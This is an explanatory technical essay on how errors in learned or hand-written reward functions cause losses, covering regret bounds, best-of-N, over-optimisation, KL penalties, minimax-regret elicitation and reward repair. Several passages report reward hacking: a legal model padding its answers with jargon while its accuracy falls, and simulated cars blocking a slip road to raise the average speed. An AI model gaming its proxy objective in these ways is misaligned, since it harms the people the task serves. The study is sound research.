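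A better result is possible if the newcomer makes Boltzmann choices based on her current estimate of the rewards, and that estimate approaches the truth. Because she occasionally makes inferior choices, the observer can infer how much she values each option by counting how often she has taken it, then converting the frequencies into rewards by taking logarithms and dividing by β. Once she has tried every option at least once, if her average error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T steps, the observer's does too, apart from a logarithmic factor.

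Abdel Sadek and colleagues list the regret of the observer's recommendations in this second case as an open problem. However, the regret of a recommendation is at most twice the largest error in the estimated rewards, so it must also shrink on average. Only their conjectured limit on the regret remains open. That limit would not get worse when the newcomer rarely takes some options.

The impossibility result also depends on giving every option its own separate reward. Suppose instead that the calm traveller's preference is a weighted sum of minutes and discomfort. If she settles on C, her weight on minutes must be below 0.3, so an observer can infer that she would take B over A if C closed. This inference depends on the assumption that she cares only about minutes and discomfort.

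## When a small error in the objective becomes a large loss

Errors in a learned reward can come from a wrong model of how people choose, noisy answers, too little data or unmeasured features. Whatever the source, the loss depends on which options the errors affect, so the average size of the errors can be a poor predictor of the loss.

### Only two policies matter

Let J(π) be the true value of policy π, and Ĵ(π) its value under the learned reward. Let π\* be the policy that is truly best and π̂ the one that is best under the learned reward. Adding and subtracting the learned values splits the regret into three parts:

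J(π\*) − J(π̂) = [J(π\*) − Ĵ(π\*)] + [Ĵ(π\*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The middle bracket is never positive, because π̂ has the highest learned value. Therefore

regret ≤ (underestimate of π\*) + (overestimate of π̂).

Suppose a planner estimates the balanced traveller's costs as 8.8 for A, 9.1 for B and 30 for C, when the true costs are 9.5, 9.0 and 11.0. It picks A, although B is the best route, and the regret is 0.5. The estimate for A is 0.7 too low and the estimate for B is 0.1 too high, so the regret could be at most 0.8. The error of 19 on C is the largest, but it does no harm because C is neither the best route nor the chosen one.

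*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an error that affects every option equally also does no harm. In the inequality, the overestimate of one policy then cancels the underestimate of the other.

Engineers usually measure a learned reward's error on data in which neither policy may ever take most of the options. Suppose a route makes up one in every 1,000 trips in the data, and the learned reward rates it 10 points too high. This adds only 0.01 to the mean error. But if the route is actually 9.9 points worse than the best one, it now looks 0.1 points better, and a planner that optimises fully will choose it for every trip. The Mirage reward described earlier, which was wrong only near one spot in a maze, caused its loss in the same way.

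### How coverage turns average error into a limit on regret

To get from the average error to a limit on regret, we need to know how well the data cover the two policies. Let π_ref be the reference policy that produced the data, and let ε² be the mean squared error of the learned reward on those data. For a single choice among options y, the coverage coefficient of a policy is

C(π) = Σ π(y)² / π_ref(y)

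It equals 1 if π is the same as π_ref, and it grows as π favours options that are rare in the data. A policy that always takes an option with a share p of the data has a coefficient of 1/p. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on the options that π takes is at most √C(π) × ε. Applying this to both policies gives

regret ≤ (√C(π\*) + √C(π̂)) × ε.

The error of 10 in the rare route's rating adds 10²/1,000 = 0.1 to the mean squared error, and the policy that always takes this route has a coefficient of 1,000. If the other ratings are correct, the policy's value can be overestimated by at most √(1,000 × 0.1) = 10, which is exactly the error in the route's rating.

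Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study this problem for language models, where an option is a response to a prompt. They prove that a better algorithm can't overcome poor coverage of the best policy. For any method and any attainable C of at least 16, there is a case in which the method does worse, by at least a quarter of √(C × ε²), than some policy with a coefficient of at most C. An engineer can still limit the other half of the loss by keeping the chosen policy close to the data.

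The most common method, best-of-N, does this only weakly. The model writes N responses and returns the one with the highest learned reward. The chance of returning any particular response is at most N times its chance in a single draw, so the coverage coefficient is at most N, and the overestimate is at most √N × ε. Suppose a planner draws N routes from the data in the same way, and all the routes except the rare one are equally good. The probability of drawing the rare route at least once is 1% for N = 10, 10% for N = 100 and 63% for N = 1,000, and the expected losses are about 0.1, 0.9 and 6.3.

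If N is too small, though, the model may never write a good response. Huang and colleagues prove a limit on the regret that combines both effects. Up to constants and a logarithmic factor, it is

R × C(π\*)/N + √N × ε

where R is the largest possible reward. Increasing N shrinks the first term and raises the second. Even with the best N, the guarantee shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), which is slower than ε when the error is small. In their experiments on school mathematics problems, accuracy under best-of-N at first rose with N and then fell, while the learned reward kept rising.

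### Route D and the harm nobody measured

More data can reduce these errors if the learned reward can represent what the person cares about. Suppose the city opens route D, which takes 8 minutes and has 3 points of discomfort. It also causes 40 points of a harm that the planner doesn't measure, such as danger to children outside a school. The other routes cause none, and each traveller's true weight on the harm is 0.5.

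| Traveller | Measured cost of D | Lowest measured cost of A, B and C | True cost of D | Regret of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 7.0 | 9.8 | 27.0 | 17.2 |
| Balanced | 5.5 | 9.0 | 25.5 | 16.5 |
| Calm | 4.0 | 5.6 | 24.0 | 18.4 |

The planner now chooses D under all three preferences. For the balanced traveller, it underestimates D's cost by 0.5 × 40 = 20 and gets B's cost right, so her regret is at most 20. Her actual regret is 20 − 3.5 = 16.5, because D beats B by 3.5 on the measured features.

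The planner can have her weights on minutes and discomfort exactly right and still make this mistake. No change to those weights would make it choose B, because D is better than B on both features. A weight of less than 1/13 on minutes would make it choose C instead of D, but C has a regret of 2.0 for a traveller who cares about time as much as comfort. Tests on the old map can't reveal the problem, because none of the old routes caused the harm.

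### When more optimisation makes things worse

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when such an omission must eventually make a person worse off. They describe the world as a list of attributes, and the person wants more of each. Resources are limited, so the attributes cannot all be high at once, and each has a lowest possible value. A robot gradually changes the world to increase a proxy objective that depends on only some of the attributes.

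In one example, a company that recommends content cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Its utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. Suppose it starts with 2 units each of revenue and engagement, and 6 units each of diversity and well-being, for a utility of 16. The squares sum to 80, so a program that maximises revenue plus engagement first raises these two without reducing the others, then takes from diversity and well-being. If it keeps the two attributes in each pair equal, utility rises to 20, where all four equal 5. This is the highest possible utility, but revenue plus engagement can still increase, so the program continues. It ends with 7.07 units each of revenue and engagement and no diversity or well-being, for a utility of 14.1.

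The general theorem assumes that utility, the proxy and resource use are continuous and increase with each attribute they depend on, and that the robot eventually pushes the proxy to its maximum. It also requires compactness, which means that, for any level of utility, the states within the resource limit that are at or above that level form a closed and bounded set. Changing the world far enough in any direction therefore either exceeds the resource limit or lowers utility below that level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under these conditions, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any chosen level, as long as an omitted attribute can fall far enough. They also prove that the guarantee fails without compactness.

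Neth objects in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the result depends heavily on the requirement on how far an attribute can fall. In one example, utility is x + y, the proxy is x, and the resource constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Neither attribute can fall below zero, so optimising the proxy ends at about (4.25, 0). Someone who starts at (3, 3) drops from a utility of 6 to 4.25, but someone who starts at (2, 2) gains 0.25. Compactness also excludes utility functions with a limit on how bad things can get, although proxies can fail under those functions too.

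Neth suggests a simpler condition. Suppose an attribute omitted from the proxy is above its minimum today, and every achievable state in which it is at its minimum is worse than today's. If optimisation settles at a maximum of the proxy, it drives all omitted attributes to their minimum, so it leaves the person worse off than at the start. This result doesn't require unbounded utility, but it describes only the end of the process, and the person may gain for a long time first.

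Like Marklund and colleagues, he separates regret from the loss relative to doing nothing. If the balanced traveller was using route A before the planner switched her to D, her regret is 16.5 and her loss relative to staying on A is 16.0.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to an agent whose proxy includes every attribute people care about, and finds conditions under which the agent's most preferred state can still be disastrous for people.

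### Keeping the omitted attributes fixed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The robot can leave every attribute the proxy omits at its current value, in which case any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. A planner that is not allowed to increase the harm would have to reject D and return to B. Alternatively, a person can keep updating the proxy so that it always contains the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. This guarantees improvement for a while if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to respond.

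The two remedies can also be combined. The person repeatedly gives the robot a proxy with the most and least important attributes, and the robot holds everything else fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this leads to the best achievable state if, in addition to the earlier conditions, utility is concave and the resource cost is convex.

Neth doubts that anyone could carry this out. The robot has to detect changes in an attribute in order to hold it fixed, and the person has to know how much every attribute matters in order to choose the next proxy. Someone who could measure all this would have little need for a proxy. He suggests stopping the optimisation when things seem to be getting worse, for which people need just a rough sense of whether life is improving, provided they notice the harm in time and the AI system lets them switch it off.

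### Accurate reward models and the policies they produce

Companies train language models with a reward model, which learns from people's comparisons of responses and then scores new ones. They usually test it by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the response the person preferred. Given the two-policy inequality, accuracy could be a poor guide to regret, because the optimised policy may produce responses unlike those in the test.

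Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured the relationship directly in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, reversing a different share of the training answers for each. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies, which gave 90 pairs. They then optimised a policy for each reward model, using either best-of-n or PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Their regret score is the improvement under the true reward from optimising the copy, divided by the improvement from optimising the true reward itself, so a higher score is better despite the name.

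The rank correlation between accuracy on a public benchmark and this score was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. More accurate reward models tended to produce better policies, but models with similar accuracy sometimes produced quite different ones.

Using more responses per prompt improved the prediction slightly. The table shows the rank correlations when the researchers generated new responses for the test.

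| Test of the reward model | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two responses per prompt | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy, five responses per prompt | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Best correlation measure, five responses | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Calibration error, five responses | 0.17 | 0.06 |

These gains are about as large as the reported margins of error, and none of the new tests beat the original benchmark for best-of-n. For a fixed total number of responses, having more responses per prompt was usually better than having more prompts. When the researchers instead fixed the number of comparisons annotators would have to make, the advantage faded for best-of-n and was not significant for PPO.

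The quality of the responses in the test also mattered, in a way that fits the inequality. For best-of-n, comparisons between middling and poor responses were the most informative. For PPO, which changes the policy more, the most informative comparisons were between very good and middling responses, which are closer to what the final policy produces. Matching the topic also helped under best-of-n. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with the outcome on mathematics, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on other topics. Under PPO, even accuracy on mathematics had a correlation of only 0.15 with the outcome on mathematics.

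Wen and colleagues also compared their results with a simple theory in which the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. The real gain is then a fixed share of the apparent gain. At 75% accuracy, for example, the share is one half, and stronger selection keeps increasing the true reward. Some pairs behaved this way, but when a different model served as the true reward, nearly every copy led to a decline. Accuracy alone couldn't distinguish the two cases. All ten models shared an architecture and differed mainly in random label errors, whereas a real reward model may share systematic mistakes with the people who trained it.

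### Measuring over-optimisation

Researchers call it over-optimisation when the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. They often measure how far a policy has moved from its starting point by the KL divergence,

K = E[log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

where the average is over the responses that π writes. Best-of-N has a divergence of about log N − (N − 1)/N, or 8.0 for N = 8,192. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the true reward rose roughly in proportion to √K, then levelled off or fell.

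Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of training data. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. After M comparisons, no policy with a divergence of at most K can improve on the reference policy by more than

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

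where p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The data term appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of m normal draws exceeds the average by at most about σ√(2 log m). With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the permitted divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

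The study tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. Smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, learned from its comparisons and then picked from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. A curve based on √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the highest true reward reached, and 95% to 96% when noise made about a third of the answers wrong. A curve based on log M fitted almost as well, and the difference was significant only for the larger models trained without noise. The study used the true reward to find the best N, which an engineer can't do, and it didn't involve human answers or policy training.

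Over-optimisation isn't inevitable in their theory. If a reward model scores every response at its expected true reward given the data, a larger divergence budget can't lower the expected true reward. Limited data alone therefore don't explain a decline; the reward model must also score some responses higher than the data justify. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* similarly reports that, depending on the errors, the true reward may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

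In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model's learned reward rose during training, but its accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 0.43. The model got 141 examples wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only 4. Its answers also grew by an average of 86 words and contained more citations and legal jargon.

Engineers can collect new comparisons of the optimised policy's responses and retrain the reward model on them, which brings the training data closer to the responses the policy now produces. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

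### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

Those who think over-optimisation is manageable point out that engineers rarely optimise a learned reward without restraint. They usually subtract a penalty, maximising

E[r̂(y)] − K/η

where r̂ is the learned reward, and a smaller η means a stronger penalty. The solution multiplies the reference policy's probability of each response by exp(η × r̂(y)) and rescales, so a response that was rare at first stays fairly rare unless its score is very high.

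Such a penalty can even help with omitted features if the reference policy reflects them. Suppose drivers who know about the school take B on 999 of every 1,000 trips and D on the other one. The balanced planner scores D 3.5 points above B. With η = 1, it sends her along D on 3.2% of trips, for an average regret of 0.53 instead of 16.5. The average regret rises to 8.6 with η = 2 and 16.1 with η = 3, so the protection shrinks quickly as the penalty weakens.

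The penalty discourages unfamiliar routes whether they are harmful or good. If D caused no harm and drivers avoided it only because it was new, the same planner with η = 1 would still use it on just 3.2% of trips and give up most of the 3.5 points it could gain.

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, prove a limit on regret that includes the error in the reward model explicitly. A program makes T choices in a row, observes a noisy reward after each, and fits one of N candidate reward functions. With probability at least 1 − δ, its total regret is at most of the order of

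η × [d × log(NT/δ) + T × ζ²]

Here d measures how hard the candidates are to tell apart, and ζ is the largest error of the best candidate on any option in any situation. Averaged over the T choices, the first term shrinks towards zero as the program learns, but the second stays at ηζ². Halving ζ reduces that term to a quarter. As in the smooth problems discussed earlier, the error is squared because, with the penalty, a small change in the learned reward changes the policy only slightly.

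The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The program knows ζ. If it doesn't, Hong and colleagues suggest running the method with a range of guesses and choosing between them, at some extra cost.
- ζ is small everywhere. In the example of the rare route, the mean error is 0.01, but ζ could be as large as 10 if the candidates can't correct the overrated route.
- The noise in the observed rewards has light tails, meaning that extreme values are very unlikely.
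- Regret is relative to the best policy after subtracting the penalty. If good responses are rare under the reference policy, this benchmark can itself be far from the best policy, so low regret may hide a large loss.

For tasks with several steps, the error term also grows with the cube of the number of steps.

A small divergence isn't always reassuring in practice either. In *Better Call Reward*, accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 0.50 to 0.33 between two early checkpoints, while the logged divergence rose from 0.0009 to 0.007. If these divergences were for whole responses, accuracy could have changed by at most about 0.08, because a divergence of K changes the probability of any event by at most √(K/2). The logged values are probably averages per token (a word or part of one), which can add up to a much larger divergence over a long answer. Some of the fall may also be chance,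 since the difference is only 14 examples.

Hong and colleagues caution that a KL penalty may fail when reward errors have heavy tails, meaning that the probability of an overestimate falls slowly as its size grows. Suppose the chance that the reference policy writes a response overrated by more than x is 1/x². Overestimates above 1,000 then occur once in a million responses. A policy that writes such responses once in a thousand times raises its average learned reward by at least about 1, at a divergence of only 0.006. If those responses are no better than the rest, the whole gain is false. With even rarer responses, a policy can get the same false gain at a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. With normally distributed errors, a false gain of one standard deviation requires a divergence of at least 0.5.

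Huang and colleagues instead recommend a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which equals (C(π) − 1)/2 and so limits the coverage coefficient in the regret bound. In the heavy-tailed example, C(π) stays close to 2 however rare the responses are, so this penalty doesn't vanish. With the right penalty strength, their method's guarantee matches the best possible one up to a constant and doesn't weaken as N grows. They also prove that a KL penalty can fail to achieve this whatever its strength. But the right strength depends on the coverage of the best policy and the error of the reward model, which are both usually unknown. Their proof also assumes that all rewards lie within a fixed range, which excludes the unlimited errors in the heavy-tailed example.

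## Choosing a policy while the preference is still uncertain

A penalty for leaving a reference policy limits the damage from a wrong objective, but it doesn't use any information about which other objectives might be right. If the preferences that are still possible can be listed, a planner can take them into account directly. Suppose a traveller is fast, balanced or calm, and the planner must choose a route before the traveller's type is known. It can summarise the costs and regrets of each route in three ways.

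| Route | Largest regret | Highest cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.6 | 9.8 | 9.5 |
| B | 1.6 | 11.4 | 9.0 |
| C | 6.6 | 16.4 | 11.0 |

The minimax-regret choice is route B, which has the smallest worst-case regret (first column). A planner that minimises the worst-case cost chooses A, and one that minimises the average cost chooses B. Minimising average regret also gives B, because each traveller's regret differs from their cost by the same amount on every route. All three rules compare costs or regrets across preferences, so those numbers must be on a common scale.

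### What each rule protects

The average can be weighted by how common each preference is. If 80% of users are fast, 10% balanced and 10% calm, the average cost is 9.71 for A and 10.68 for B, so A is better on average. Minimax regret still leads to B because it doesn't account for how rare calm travellers are.

Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, reply that these probabilities are often unavailable, because it is hard to say how likely each utility function is across a wide range of users. Calculating with such probabilities also usually requires approximations. Upper and lower bounds are easier to obtain. Minimax regret also guarantees that the average regret of B can't exceed 1.6, whatever the probabilities are. Boutilier and colleagues report that procurement clients who use such software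 want this kind of guarantee, because they don't want to "leave money on the table" even if the odds are low.

Worst-case cost is the natural rule when nobody should have to bear more than a certain cost. If any cost above 10 is intolerable, only A is safe for all three travellers. But the rule is sensitive to costs that the choice of route can't affect. Suppose calm travellers hate leaving home, which adds 10 to their cost on every route. The highest costs become 19.2 for A, 16.6 for B and 16.4 for C, so the planner switches to C, the worst of the three routes for a fast traveller. The regrets don't change, and B still has the lowest average cost. Regan and Boutilier similarly argue for minimax regret on the grounds that a policy should count as bad under a reward function only if another policy would do better under that same function.

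### Finding the answer among billions of options

Boutilier and colleagues study products that a customer can configure, such as rental cars. Let U be the set of utility functions the customer might have, where higher utility is better. They define minimax regret in three stages:

R(x, x') = the maximum of u(x') − u(x) over all u in U

MR(x) = the maximum of R(x, x') over all available options x'

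MMR = the minimum of MR(x) over all available options x

The first line is the most the customer could lose by getting x instead of x'. The second is the most she could lose by getting x instead of any other option, and the third is the smallest such loss the program can guarantee.

With billions of options, the program can't compare every pair, so it keeps a short list of rivals. It finds the option whose largest regret against that list is smallest, then searches all the options for the rival that gives this choice the largest regret. If that regret is larger than the regret against any rival on the list, the program adds the new rival and repeats both steps.

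On the three-route map, a program that starts with A as the only rival chooses A, with no regret. The search then finds that a calm traveller would lose 3.6 by taking A instead of C, so the program adds C to its list of rivals. Against A and C, the best choice is B, with a largest regret of 1.6. No other route raises this number, so the program stops. In every round, the regret against the listed rivals is a lower limit on the true minimax regret, and the regret found by the full search is an upper limit. A program that runs out of time can therefore report that its choice's largest regret exceeds the minimum by at most the difference between these limits.

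Boutilier and colleagues make the search manageable by writing utility as a sum of parts that each depend on a few attributes. Their car-rental problem has 26 attributes and about 62 billion possible cars, but only 435 utility values to bound. The program found the minimax-regret car in 15 seconds, after adding just 63 rivals. A house-buying problem with 48 million possibilities took half a second and required seven rivals. In random problems, the time grew exponentially with the number of attributes but fell sharply as the bounds on utility tightened.

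### Asking questions until the regret is small

If the minimax regret is too high, the program asks the customer a question. A bound question asks whether one of the utility values is at least some number b. An interviewer can also phrase this as a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble.

Suppose a traveller's weight on minutes could be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8. A route's regret is largest at an end of the range, so the planner again chooses B, which has a maximum regret of 1.6. It then asks the traveller whether her weight is at least 0.5. If she says yes, it can choose A, with a maximum regret of 0.5. If she says no, it can choose B, with a maximum regret of 1.0. If she says no and then says her weight is at least 0.35, B is optimal for every remaining weight, so the planner can stop asking.

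One way to choose questions is to halve the largest gap between the upper and lower bounds on a value. This method has the best theoretical guarantee, but it can waste questions on values that don't matter. For example, no luxury sedan in the car-rental problem has a four-cylinder engine, so there is no point in asking how much a customer would like one. In *Regret-Based Utility Elicitation*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues instead concentrate on values relevant to the current recommendation. They report that such heuristics found optimal or nearly optimal products with far fewer questions than the halving method. The robot planners follow a similar principle when they ask about the two paths whose confusion would cause the greatest loss.

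### When the choice is a policy

Regan and Boutilier extend the method to Markov decision processes with an uncertain reward function. Let f be the visitation frequencies of the chosen policy, g those of a rival policy, and r a possible reward function. The problem is to find

the minimum over f of the maximum over r and g of (r · g − r · f).

This problem can't be solved backwards one step at a time, as many decision processes can, because treating each step separately would allow the reward function to change along the way. The resulting policy would guard against preferences that nobody has, such as wanting speed at one intersection and calm at the next.

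Regan and Boutilier therefore alternate between two steps, as in the method for products. Choosing the best policy against a list of rivals is a linear program and can be solved quickly. Finding the worst reward function and rival for that policy is much slower, because it requires a yes-or-no variable for every action in every state, or 128 variables for a process with 32 states and 4 actions. Letting these variables take fractional values speeds up the search, but the alternation may then stop early and give only a lower bound on the minimax regret.

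The planner can also choose at random, which can reduce the largest expected regret. If the planner takes A on one trip in seven and B on the rest, the expected regret is 1.37 for both the fast and the calm traveller, whereas always taking B gives a largest regret of 1.6. A calm traveller sent along A still has a regret of 3.6 on that trip.

Regan and Boutilier's later paper, *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, uses the fact that the worst rival is always optimal for some possible reward function. Policies that are never optimal, like the route of 16 minutes and 4 points, can therefore be left off the list of rivals. However, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier concede that so many policies generally remain that this advantage is undermined. They add and remove policies as the answers come in, which gives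 an approximation.

To choose each question, Regan and Boutilier multiply the gap between each reward's upper and lower bounds by how often the current policy or its worst rival collects that reward, then ask about the reward with the highest product. They tested this method on random decision processes and on the automatic management of computer systems, and report that it led to near-optimal policies while much of the reward function was still imprecise.

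People may struggle to judge the reward for a single action, partly because they confuse it with the value of whatever comes next. Shao and colleagues ask them to compare whole policies instead. Their program finds a benchmark policy that the user likes, then other policies whose features differ from it in as many independent directions as possible. The user compares each of these policies with a gamble in which she follows the benchmark with probability α and otherwise stays at home, which has a value of zero. If she can't choose between the two when α is 0.7, the policy is worth about 0.7 times the benchmark. With enough of these ratios, the program can estimate the weights she gives the objectives by solving linear equations. The number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of objectives.

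### How a route that nobody takes can change the choice

The standard objection to minimax regret is that the choice between two options can depend on whether a third is available. Suppose the city opens route E, which takes 4 minutes and has 20 points of discomfort. Its cost is 7.2 for the fast traveller, 12.0 for the balanced one and 16.8 for the calm one.

| Route | Regret under fast | Regret under balanced | Regret under calm | Largest regret |
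|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.6 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| B | 4.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| C | 9.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 9.2 |
| E | 0 | 3.0 | 11.2 | 11.2 |

The planner now chooses A instead of B, even though neither route has changed and E is the last route it would choose. Someone who wanted more traffic on A could cause this switch by adding E to the map. The other two rules don't have this problem. E has an average cost of 12.0 and a highest cost of 16.8, so the planner would still choose B by average cost and A by highest cost.

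Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. One reply is that E is relevant to a fast traveller. Before E opened, she lost 1.6 by taking B. Now she loses 4.2, because E would have given her a much better journey. A planner meant to limit missed opportunities should respond when the opportunities change. This defence works only if E is available, so the list of alternatives must leave out routes that nobody could take.

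Boutilier and colleagues also use minimax regret mainly to decide what to ask, and the answer can settle which route to choose. If the traveller says she prefers A to B, she must be fast, and the planner sends her along E. If she prefers B, she is balanced or calm, and B has the smallest maximum regret whether or not E exists. More generally, once a route is optimal for every remaining preference, adding another route can change the choice only if the new route is better under at least one of those preferences. Without further questions, though, the objection still applies, and an engineer can justify A over B only by pointing to a route that the planner won't use.

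### Regret when training on human feedback

A company training a language model usually has to fix the policy before it knows how far the learned reward is from what users want. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) apply minimax regret to this problem. They treat the distribution of users' reward functions as uncertain, and allow any distribution within a given Wasserstein distance of the learned reward. This distance measures how far scores must move to turn one distribution into another. They show that, because a policy's value depends only on the average reward, it is enough to let the average scores of all responses to a prompt change by a total of at most some bound δ.

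Let r̂ᵢ be the learned score of response i and πᵢ the probability that the policy writes it. The largest possible regret is then

δ + max over i of (r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ) − Σ πᵢr̂ᵢ

The worst change adds all of δ to the response with the highest r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ. This response has a high score, but the policy produces it too rarely.

The more common approach, distributionally robust optimisation, maximises the worst-case value instead. The worst change then subtracts δ from whichever response the policy writes most often, so the policy maximises

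Σ πᵢr̂ᵢ − δ × (the largest πᵢ)

The penalty is the same whether the most frequent response has the best score or the worst.

The balanced traveller shows the difference. Measured relative to C, her scores are 2.0 for B, 1.5 for A and 0 for C. Suppose these scores could be wrong by a total of 1 point.

| Policy | Share of trips on B, A | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret | Regret if the scores are right |
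|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the scores | 100%, 0% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Best worst-case value | 50%, 50% | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Smallest worst-case regret | 75%, 25% | 1.13 | 0.38 | 0.13 |

Choosing the policy with the best worst-case value ignores the evidence that B is better than A. If the scores are right, that policy loses twice as much as the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. Its worst-case regret is even larger than that of trusting the scores.

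Wang and colleagues prove that if the learned reward ranks all the responses correctly, the regret-based policy has at least as high a true value as the policy based on worst-case value. With a correct ranking, though, always writing the top response would be better still, so the result doesn't show that hedging helps. They also bound the regret of each method. The bound for the worst-case method depends on how well the data cover the best policy, while the bound for the regret-based method depends on how much the best policy differs from plausible rivals. The second bound can be much smaller when these policies are similar, but it isn't always.

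As δ grows, the regret-based policy spreads its probability over more responses, approaching a uniform distribution over all of them. This is reasonable caution with three routes, but a language model that wrote every possible string equally often would produce gibberish, so the choice of δ matters a good deal.

### A bonus for neglected responses

No program can list every response to a prompt, so Wang and colleagues modify GRPO, a training method that samples a group of responses and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They add a bonus to each response's score. The bonus is proportional to

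exp((r̂ − δπ)/τ)

where π is the response's probability relative to the others in the group. A smaller τ concentrates the bonus on fewer responses. The budget δ starts at a base level and grows with the KL divergence from the initial policy, because the learned reward is likely to be less reliable on unfamiliar responses. There is no separate penalty for moving away from the initial policy.

They trained a model with half a billion parameters on one reward model and evaluated it with a larger reward model that agreed with the first on 85.7% of comparisons. The table shows the highest average improvement over the initial policy across five runs, as measured by the larger model. The last column gives the improvement in the learned reward at the same point.

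| Method | Highest improvement | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| Several reward models, minus their disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 |
| Regret, whole bonus to one response | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Regret, shared bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 |

Optimising the worst-case value did worse than using no protection, which supports the claim that this approach is too cautious. The evidence that minimising regret improves on ordinary training is weaker. The simpler regret method performed worse than GRPO, so the gain depends on sharing the bonus and letting the budget grow. Wang and colleagues also used the stronger reward model to set the initial budget and tune the other settings. An engineer without such a model would need human judgements instead and have to decide when to stop training without seeing where the true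 reward peaks.

### Repairing a reward by testing its best policy

Hedging accepts the uncertainty about the objective, but an engineer who can still ask questions may be able to correct the objective. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* starts from a reward function that someone has written by hand, and learns a correction g for each step:

repaired reward = hand-written reward + g

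In each round, the program trains a policy on the current repaired reward. A person then compares this policy's behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one already in use, and the program updates g to fit all the comparisons so far. These comparisons test the policy most likely to exploit an overrated option.

Route D causes a harm that its measured cost omits. For the balanced traveller, that cost is 5.5, against 9.0 for B. If B is the reference, she compares the two and prefers B. Adding 3.6 to D's cost is enough to make the planner choose B, although the unmeasured harm is worth 20. The corrected reward then leads to no regret while B is open, but it still understates D's harm. If B closes, the planner chooses D at 9.1 over A at 9.5, with a regret of 16.0. Correcting this would require another round of comparisons.

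An answer that contradicts the hand-written reward doesn't show whether the preferred behaviour should score higher or the rejected behaviour lower. The program favours lowering the rejected behaviour's score, on the assumption that faulty rewards are usually too high. It also discourages changes to the scores of behaviour that the hand-written reward already ranked correctly. Both tendencies weaken over the rounds, in case the assumption is false.

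The paper proves that the total regret over T rounds grows roughly in proportion to √T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that a person's total reward is a weighted sum of known features and that her answers follow a standard model of noisy choice. It covers only a version of the method that switches to the most informative pair of policies when comparisons with the reference would reveal too little. Finding that pair is impractical in large problems, so the experiments always used comparisons with the reference.

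A weaker guarantee applies to the version in the experiments. If the trained policy stops changing from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy under the person's true reward. If the reference policy were better, her answers would have made the repaired reward rank it above the trained policy, which then wouldn't be optimal under that reward. This assumes error-free answers based on regret and a comparison of every pair of trajectories the two policies can produce. The guarantee also doesn't limit how far the trained policy can be from the best one available.

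The four test problems have rewards that are known to fail. In traffic control, for example, the hand-written reward is the average speed, and self-driving cars maximise it by blocking a slip road so nobody else can join the motorway. In glucose monitoring, the reward gives more weight to the cost of treatment than to the patient's health. Policies optimised for the repaired rewards beat the reference policy in all four problems. By the end, the method matched or outperformed every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch and repairing the reward with questions chosen for their uncertainty. It was already well ahead after two updates, except in traffic control. When the researchers replaced their loss function with the usual one, the repaired reward began to score the reference policy's mistakes too highly, and the results became less stable.

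The method matched or beat the alternatives even with a randomly initialised reference policy. However, the experiments used only three runs per method, and a program generated all the answers from the true reward. Each answer compared two complete trajectories, which in the glucose problem could be 5,760 steps long. A doctor would find it much harder to say which of two such records was better for the patient.
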